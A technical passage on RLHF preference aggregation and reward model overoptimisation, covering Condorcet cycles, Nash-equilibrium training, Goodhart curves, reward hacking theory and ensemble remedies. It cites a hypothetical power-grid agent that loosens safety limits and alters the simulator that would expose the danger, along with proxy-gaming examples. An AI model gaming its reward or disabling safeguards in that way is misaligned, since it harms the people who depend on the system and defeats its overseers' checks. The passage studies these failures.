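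If every rater ranked the answers consistently, the shares preferring A over B, B over C and C over A could add up to at most 200%, because each rater could hold at most two of those preferences. They add up to 210%, so at least a tenth of the raters must have circular preferences themselves, perhaps because they judge one pair by accuracy and another by tone. If the 90% were 75%, consistent raters could produce the figures, and A would still have the highest score.

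### When a score can match the majority

The Bradley–Terry model requires scores to predict how often people choose each answer. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that the score be higher for whichever answer in a pair the majority prefers. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a score exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Without a cycle, the majority's choices put all the answers in one order, and numbering them from the bottom up gives the score.

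We can find out whether there is a cycle by checking every group of three answers, because any longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle of their own. To find them, we compare the longer cycle's first answer with its third. If the third wins, the first three answers form a cycle. If the first wins, we can leave out the second answer and still have a cycle. Repeating this eventually produces a cycle of three.

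Training may fail to find a suitable score even when one exists. In the last section, adding Z (a slightly worse wording of Y) moved the top score from X to Y, although the order X, Y, Z agrees with every majority. Liu and colleagues give a similar example.

A cycle can also be harmless. In another of their examples, three answers form a cycle but each loses narrowly to a fourth. These preferences fail the test of representability because no score can match every majority. But there is a strong case that the fourth answer is the best, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would rank it first.

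### How likely a cycle is

If three raters each pick one of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Ten answers contain 120 groups of three, so on average about seven of these groups would be cycles. Liu and colleagues prove that with at least three labellers and $n$ responses,

$$P(\text{cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows.

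Random rankings are unrealistic, because some answers are better than others. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the same kind of bound for the Luce model, in which each response $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. A labeller picks her top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks each next response the same way from those that remain. The theorem requires all the weights to stay within a fixed range, however many responses there are.

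Under the same assumptions, it becomes rare for any response to beat all the others. With $m$ labellers, the probability that one does shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}$$

where $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ is half the number of labellers, rounded up. For three labellers this is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many responses make such a winner about ten times rarer. The probability still falls to zero if some labellers rank the responses in any way they like, provided that a large enough majority follows the Luce model.

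These theorems show less about human preferences than they seem to, because the cycles arise from asking only a few people. Under the Luce model, a labeller's choice between two responses follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the weights as the strengths. A majority of the whole population therefore always prefers the response with the larger weight, so there are no cycles, and the logarithms of the weights are a perfect reward function.

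For example, if three answers have weights of 3, 2 and 1, then 60% of the population prefer the best answer to the middle one, 67% prefer the middle one to the worst, and 75% prefer the best to the worst. A panel of three labellers still has a 1 in 30 chance of producing a cycle. That chance falls towards zero as the panel grows, but in the theorem the number of labellers stays fixed while the number of responses grows without limit. Under Liu and colleagues' own assumptions, a reward model captures the population's preferences exactly, even though they conclude that reward models can't accurately capture human preferences.

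Other patterns of disagreement rule out cycles. Suppose people disagree only about length, and each prefers whichever answer is closer to her ideal. The answer that suits the median rater best then beats any longer one, because she and everyone who wants a shorter answer prefer it, and it beats any shorter one for the same reason. The economist Duncan Black proved in the 1940s that majorities don't cycle when people have preferences of this kind.

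If a large population splits evenly between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, asking more people won't remove the cycle. Whether reward models face this problem depends on how people's preferences are distributed, which the theorems assume rather than measure. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that labellers typically rank only a few responses and that training usually stops before the policy settles on a single response.

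### An optimum without a score

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the built-in transitivity of score-based models as their decisive disadvantage. Nash learning from human feedback, the method that Munos and colleagues propose, drops the score. It trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the probability that a random person prefers one to the other. It then looks for the policy

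$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$.

We can picture this as a game in which two players each choose a policy, a person compares one response from each, and the player whose response she prefers wins. The formula selects the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

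Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this kind has such a solution. Here the solution wins at least half the time against every opponent. No policy can guarantee more, because the opponent can copy it.

In our unequal cycle, write $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ for the probabilities of giving each answer. At equilibrium, every answer must win exactly half of its comparisons against this mixture. Counting each result as percentage points above or below 50, this means that

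$$40\,p_B = 10\,p_C, \qquad 10\,p_C = 40\,p_A, \qquad 10\,p_A = 10\,p_B$$

so the policy gives A and B with probability 1/6 each and C with probability 2/3. The reward model's favourite appears only one time in six. Always giving A would lose 60% of comparisons to a policy that always gave C, and giving the three answers equally often would lose 60% to one that always gave A.

C appears most often, even though it wins one contest and loses the other, both by 60 to 40. In a three-way cycle, each answer's share is proportional to the margin of the contest between the other two, and A beats B by the largest margin. The policy has to give C often enough that C's wins over A offset B's losses to A.

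Liu and colleagues prove that when one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium always gives that answer. The equilibrium is therefore less sensitive to near-copies than the fitted score is. For example, adding Z to X and Y leaves the equilibrium at X, because X still beats both. But adding an answer that completes a cycle changes the equilibrium. The policy always gives A when only A and B are available, but it gives A a sixth of the time once C is added.

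Several policies can be optimal in this sense. If people are evenly split between two answers, any mixture of them is an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy leaves exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes this to the strict curvature the penalty adds to each player's objective.

### Finding the equilibrium by self-play

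Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the same solution, known in voting theory as the minimax winner. They prove that one agent can find it by playing against itself. The agent produces several attempts at a task, and the reward for each attempt is the share of the agent's other attempts that it beats, so the rewards change as the agent's policy changes.

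The policy can keep moving round the cycle, and their guarantee applies to its average over training. In one test with a simulated four-legged robot, each run lost to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, so every finishing position lost to another further round. The robot kept tracing full circles, which on average is the kind of behaviour the equilibrium requires. In theory, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues avoids this circling by playing against a blend of the current and reference policies.

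Swamy and colleagues also prove that reward-based methods can miss the minimax winner. In their example, the winner is a mix of three options, with two used equally often and the third less often. A reward can single out one option or leave some tied, but maximising it doesn't require these proportions. The researchers tested this by combining three simulated populations, each with a consistent ranking of three options. Self-play found the minimax winner almost exactly, while the policy trained with a reward model typically settled on one option.

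The evidence for language models is weaker. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had another language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. The best Nash-trained model's summaries beat the RLHF model's in 59.8% of comparisons, but those from the model trained by pure self-play did so in only 48.9%. The researchers say the experiment doesn't show that either approach is better, partly because Nash training used a preference model and RLHF used a reward model.

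### What the equilibrium gives up

A policy found this way is unbeaten, but it may not beat the alternatives. In our cycle, it only ties with always giving A, always giving B or always giving C. A developer also has no number that she can watch rise during training. She could replace a model that gives C with one that gives B, then with one that gives A, then with one that gives C again. People would prefer each new model to the one before it, even though the last gives the same answer as the first.

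The game also doesn't account for how much better one answer is than another. In the last section's example, the equilibrium gives everyone X, worth 0.55 on average, when Y is worth 0.945. The same problem arises across prompts. Suppose one model scores 0 on every prompt, and another scores 3 on 80% of prompts and −20 on the rest. The second has the lower average score, −1.6, but under the Bradley–Terry model it wins 76% of comparisons, because a terrible answer loses only one comparison, however bad it is. Munos and colleagues criticise reward models because maximising the score can conflict with what people prefer in comparisons, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In this case I would go by the score and choose the first model.

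Randomising can be fairer, but it doesn't make people better off on average. With the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, always giving A gives one rater her first choice, one her second and one her last. Choosing A, B or C with equal probability gives every rater her first, second and last choice a third of the time each, so the average is the same. Randomising also means that people who ask the same question can get different answers for no reason they would recognise.

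The equilibrium mixture can also leave out an answer that most people prefer to one it includes. Liu and colleagues give an example with a cycle of four answers, in which two-thirds of people prefer the omitted answer to one that the mixture uses.

The mixture does offer stability against small changes in the population. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three types of people each have a preference about a different pair of answers and are indifferent about the other pairs. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three answers with probabilities 35%, 35% and 30%, while the policy that is optimal under the reward model always gives the first answer. If the first type grows to slightly more than a third of the population, that policy switches to always giving the second answer, but the equilibrium barely changes.

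### Do individual people choose in circles?

The best-known evidence that people's preferences can form a circle is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky offered people a series of gambles, each with a slightly larger prize and a slightly smaller chance of winning than the one before. Some people chose the larger prize when two gambles had nearly the same chance of winning, but chose the safer gamble when they compared opposite ends of the series, where the difference in chances was obvious. Swamy and colleagues cite the study as evidence against transitive preferences, while Munos and colleagues treat the question as unsettled.

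In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober disputed the evidence, arguing that data from many such studies, including Tversky's, are consistent with people who always have a transitive ranking but don't always have the same one. Someone who holds each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her choices look circular even though each of her rankings is transitive. The 200% limit from earlier helps to tell the two explanations apart, because the three shares can't add up to more than 200% if she is only switching between transitive rankings.

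The dispute matters less for a reward model than for psychology, because under either explanation no fixed score reproduces how often she makes each choice. But if her ranking varies with something the developer can observe, such as whether she is in a hurry, a model that takes this into account might remove the cycle.

### Majorities and model judges

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent, and Liu and colleagues cite a documented case from a large electorate. It is much less clear how often this happens with chatbot answers, because measuring it requires many people to compare all three pairs from the same set of three answers, and most preference datasets don't include such comparisons. Liu and colleagues report that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three answers produce a cycle, but this figure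 comes from a simulation rather than from people's actual preferences.

Researchers have measured cycles more directly in language models that act as judges. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but they tested transitivity only in model judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges compare answers from groups of three chatbots.

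| Judge | Study | Cyclic or otherwise non-transitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9–22.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of groups of three. GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to this rate. Xu and colleagues suggest that it couldn't tell which answer was better and chose mainly by biases such as the order in which the answers appeared. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three chatbots were similarly good. When the researchers averaged its judgements over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 chatbots they compared.

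Other measures give very different figures. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of *answers* that belong to any non-transitive group, and ties can help to link a group together. If 14 answers are in a perfect order except that the last one beats the first, all 14 belong to one non-transitive group. This measure then gives 100%, although only 12 of the 364 groups of three (3.3%) are cycles.

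Some of these cycles are probably errors. When Yu and colleagues removed the judgements that caused them and trained a new judge on the rest, its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that rewriting the losing answer to add an irrelevant feature, such as a more assertive tone, reversed about 35% of judges' direct comparisons. When the judges scored each answer separately, only 9% of preferences changed.

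Scores assigned to each answer separately can't form a cycle, so they would hide a genuine conflict between groups of people. A preference model can represent such a conflict, but it can also turn a judge's mistakes into cycles. If a developer trains a chatbot on the choices of a judge like GPT-3.5-Turbo, the equilibrium may mix several answers only because the judge compared them unreliably.

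## Optimising against a stand-in for human judgement

The harder a developer optimises against a model judge or a reward model, the more its mistakes matter, even if the reward model is fairly accurate. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Drawing more responses in best-of-n sampling gives more chances to find an overrated one.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The reward model still has an optimum, but that optimum fails the test of validity. The law doesn't specify how far a reward model can be optimised before it stops being a good measure, and one that stays useful for most of the way to its optimum is much better than one that fails at once.

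### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how soon overoptimisation starts. They needed to evaluate responses at many stages of optimisation, and hiring people to make enough judgements to detect small differences would have been expensive. Instead, they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth.

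The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised the responses of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each smaller model's score, the proxy reward, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold reward throughout.

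As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n chose these answers:

| Responses drawn | Answer chosen | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
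| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Among 10 responses, the proxy gave its highest score to the sponge, which is the usual answer. When the number rose to 100, the top response was a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored much lower. Results for single prompts can change abruptly in this way, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

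### Two formulas for the curve

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is a natural unit because it can grow in proportion to a change in the model's behaviour. For example, if a model's response lengths follow a bell curve and training shifts the whole curve by $s$ standard deviations, the divergence is $s^2/2$ nats, so doubling the shift quadruples the divergence but only doubles $d$.

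For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of responses:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives a divergence of 1.4 nats for 10 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an upper bound. For example, a model that always gave the same response would have a divergence of zero however many responses a developer drew.

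With the gold reward set to 0 at the start, these formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 responses. The reward at the peak is $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1.25$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the height of the peak, but that is its location.) Drawing 10 responses gives a gold reward of 0.90, and drawing 60,000 still gives 1.16. The gold reward returns to 0 only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion responses. In this example, a developer would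 run out of computing power long before best-of-n did serious harm.

Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Under its scaling law, the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it peaks at 1.36 after about 7.4 nats of KL divergence and falls back to 0 after about 55.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data for up to 1,000 responses, and the law then held in a demanding test with 60,000. The law for reinforcement learning is less secure. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't be right at the start of training, as they acknowledge. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

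Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. This makes KL divergence a poor way to compare the two methods, because a policy can change in ways that add divergence without affecting either reward model's score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

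### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, while $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew, so a policy could be optimised further against a larger proxy before the gold reward dropped.

More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

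Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its responses were better to begin with. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes. In their setup, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping optimisation early.

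Their formula also suggests how much a developer could gain by collecting new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues recommended after the endless rally in Pong. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the law predicts

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

In the example above, one new round of comparisons halfway to the old peak would raise the gold reward at that peak from 1.36 to 2.30. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every stage and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested. The formula must also fail at some point, because it predicts that gains grow without limit as stages are added.

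### Why the gold reward falls

It isn't obvious that the gold reward should fall at all. An imperfect proxy might simply deliver less than it promises. Suppose the proxy reward $\hat{X}$ is the gold reward $X$ plus an independent random error $Z$. If both follow normal distributions, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

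If the averages are 0 and the variances are equal, a response with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1, and one with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2. Only half of each gain in proxy reward carries over, but more optimisation still always raises the expected gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that this effect, called regressional Goodhart, can't explain their curves without some other kind of error.

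One possible explanation is that the proxy makes rare, large errors. Suppose gold rewards follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds a bonus of 10 to one response in 1,000 at random. If we draw 100 responses and choose the one with the highest proxy score, its gold reward averages about 2.3, because usually none of the 100 has the bonus. If we draw 3,000, a few almost always have it, and one of those is chosen even when other responses are better, so the average drops to about 0.9.

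Even errors like these can't push average quality below its starting point of 0 if they are independent of quality. For any given error, best-of-n is at least as likely to choose a better response as a worse one, so it never favours bad responses. Optimisation can leave people worse off than they began only if the proxy overrates responses because of something that makes them bad.

For example, longer answers may be better among ordinary responses, so the reward model learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it past the point where people would lose patience. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers to questions that needed short ones. They call this extremal Goodhart and believe it is the main cause of the fall.

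A simple model of length produces exactly the best-of-n curve. Suppose the quality of a response is $0.71s - 0.1s^2$, where $s$ is its length in standard deviations above the average. If optimisation shifts all the lengths upwards, average quality rises and falls as in the example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Quality peaks at about 3.5 standard deviations, and only about one ordinary response in 5,000 is that long. Raters who compare ordinary responses would hardly ever see one that was too long, so the data would contain almost no evidence of the peak.

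Gao and colleagues also warn that their models couldn't deliberately manipulate the proxy. A model that could do so might not follow these curves.

### Which proxies are safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when a proxy can avoid the problem despite being cruder than the true reward. (The discussion of the boat race cites this paper, under its other title, for the theorem on unhackable rewards.) Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner.

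If the owner rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, any plan that earns more reward is at least as good for her, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If she rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic earns more reward than cleaning both other rooms, even though she would rather have those two cleaned.

The safe case is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. This earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and is worth 1.9 to the owner. Always cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 but is worth only 1 to her. Switching to the attic alone therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

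A language model's policy is always a set of probabilities, so the stochastic case is the relevant one for RLHF. Suppose the true reward and the proxy reward are unhackable, and some response has the same true reward as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best response and a 40% chance of the worst. The response must then have the same proxy reward as that gamble. If its proxy reward matched a 70% chance of the best response instead, a gamble with a 65% chance would be better than the response by the true reward and worse by the proxy, which unhackability rules out.

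This has to hold for every response, so the proxy can differ from the true reward only in its zero point and scale, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every response. With many prompts, this becomes the condition that Whitfill and Slocum found for two scores to rank all models the same way. A reward model learned from a finite set of comparisons is unlikely to meet it. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy.

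But a hackable proxy needn't lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters if a dishwashing reward undervalues solving it. They also acknowledge that developers have usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. They advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking the policy before deploying it.

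Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has less true reward than the policy it started from. This definition is closer to what a developer would worry about, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. In the best-of-n example, the gold reward starts to fall at 6.25 nats, but this definition would count the result as hacking only beyond 25 nats.

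### From disappointing to catastrophic

A chatbot that falls below its starting point gives worse answers, but an agent that acts in the world could do much more damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how bad the optimum of a proxy can be when the proxy rewards outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. The paper's setting includes rewards learned from human comparisons.

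Marklund and colleagues compare a humanoid robot that has random, untrained controls with a supremely capable robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward. The first falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second might make the world uninhabitable for people. They define catastrophic performance as anything below a threshold between these two levels. An extremely capable agent with a poor proxy can therefore do worse than an agent that has learned nothing.

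They then ask how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain to avoid this. Let $V^\dagger$ be the safety threshold, and let $q$ be a small number that reflects how well an agent does by maximising an unrelated reward. Let $p_{\text{att}}$ be the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome in an environment not known in advance. Under the theorem's assumptions, the proxy must contain at least

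$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left(V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right)$$

bits of information about the true reward. For example, if $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $q = 0.01$, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If each outcome has only a one in a million chance of being possible, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so that takes at least 2.3 million comparisons. The division by $p_{\text{att}}$ arises because knowing one safe outcome isn't enough. The agent may find that it can't achieve that one, and then it needs another, and so on down a long list.

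The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. This is a strong assumption, because a reward model is meant to generalise from some outcomes to others. Someone who has learned that one blackout is bad can guess that the next one will be too. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which the proxy generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. They argue that an agent could still need millions or billions of groups, but their argument is informal and concerns an imagined coding agent.

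The bound is also weak for a chatbot that writes one response, if the outcome is just the text. The chatbot can produce any text, so $p_{\text{att}}$ is 1 and a few bits satisfy the formula. The result matters more for agents, such as one running a power grid's software. In the paper's example, a proxy that counts outages leads the agent to loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and then to alter the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

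Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, however tight the limit on a proxy's information, some proxy within that limit does better than an uninformed policy when optimised by some limited amount. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, agrees with the shape of Gao and colleagues' curves, but it shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and the developer's may not be one. Marklund and colleagues' results assume that the reward stays fixed while the agent learns, so they don't rule out that asking people for more feedback during learning could avoid catastrophe.

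### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats on the divergence from the starting policy, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

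Their derivation treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses suitable, and the policy has to choose one of those. They prove that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

A policy that ignores quality produces responses of average quality, and moving it by $K$ nats can raise that average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which explains one limit. The other arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The best of that many draws from a bell curve is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above average. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so the expected quality of those responses is only average.

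If one response in 100 suits a given prompt and $\sigma$ is 1, the gain is at most 3.6 with 30,000 comparisons and 4.2 with 300,000, so ten times the data raises the limit by about 17%.

The formula also suggests that a developer should let $K$ grow in step with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, drawing 10,000 responses instead of 1,000 adds about 2.3 nats, so the number of responses can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. This rate follows from the upper bound. The method that Aouad and colleagues construct to show what is achievable guarantees only half as many extra nats.

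The bound levels off and never falls, unlike the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In the proof, the proxy score of each response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Average gold reward then equals average proxy reward, so raising one raises the other. If the data contain no information about a response, it gets the average score. An ordinary reward model doesn't follow this rule and can give an unfamiliar response a very high score. The gold reward therefore falls because the model gives unfamiliar responses high scores that the data don't justify, and a shortage of data alone would not cause this.

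Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy achieved. Besides best-of-n, they tried tilting, which makes high-scoring responses more likely without retraining the model. They generated the noisy labels with the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of the gold model's choices.

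The table gives the share of the variation in peak gold reward that each formula explained ($R^2$) in four of their ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
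| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker, because $\log M$ only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and a square root is almost a straight line over such a short range. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the larger proxies with exact labels, but the two are barely distinguishable for the smallest proxy, and $\log M$ fits slightly better with noisy labels. The 97% to 99% quality of fit reported in the abstract covers only the settings with exact labels.

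The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so part of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The researchers also didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning, where the gold reward can fall further.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

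DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of the KL penalty. They measured how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

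Performance rose with divergence and then declined. Models with a weak penalty often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. The largest showed little or no decline with one method, IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of pushing them ever further apart.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with the win rate in place of the gold reward. But a formula with the same form as the best-of-n law fitted about equally well, so the results don't show which is right.

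Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that very different policies can minimise DPO's loss equally well. Suppose the data contain two comparisons between answers A and B, with A preferred in one and B in the other, and answer C never appears. If the starting policy gives A and B the same probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% achieves this, and so does one that gives each of them 1% and C the remaining 98%.

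The researchers prove that when data have this kind of gap, infinitely many policies achieve the lowest possible loss. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences of actions that weren't in the data. A separate reward model also leaves C's score undetermined, but an error there affects the policy only if the optimiser finds C.

### Reward models that agree until optimisation

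Human comparisons don't determine how a reward model scores an unusual response, so the score depends on the details of training. To measure how much these details matter, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes, changing only the random seeds. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each.

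The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on unseen comparisons, the usual test. For the largest models on a summarising task, it averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses to the same prompt, they disagreed more than half the time, on both the summarising task and a chatbot task. The response one model chose also scored significantly lower on the others, especially those with a different pretraining seed. Using larger reward models didn't eliminate this gap, and reinforcement learning increased the disagreements.

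Each of these reward models has its own optimum, and the choice between them depends only on a random seed. Much of the reward an optimiser gains from one model is specific to that model's seed.

One remedy is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. One model may score an off-topic answer too highly while the other four do not, and a cautious rule, such as taking the average score minus the standard deviation, then lowers the answer's score. Combining scores is complicated by the arbitrary zero of the Bradley–Terry model. If one model scores two answers 1 and 0 while another scores them 100 and 101, taking the lower score for each answer ignores the second model entirely. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

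Groups of five reward models were more robust than single ones, especially when each model was pretrained with a different seed. Pretraining five language models takes a lot of compute, and *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several variants that need less, such as one shared network with several scoring layers. These variants may lose the benefit, because models that share pretraining tend to make the same mistakes.

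No way of combining reward models' scores can correct a mistake that all the models make. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the reward models for each task had learned from the same labelled data and made similar mistakes. Optimising for factual accuracy still made summaries too short, optimising for quality made them too long, and chatbots trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts.

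### The gold reward is also a model

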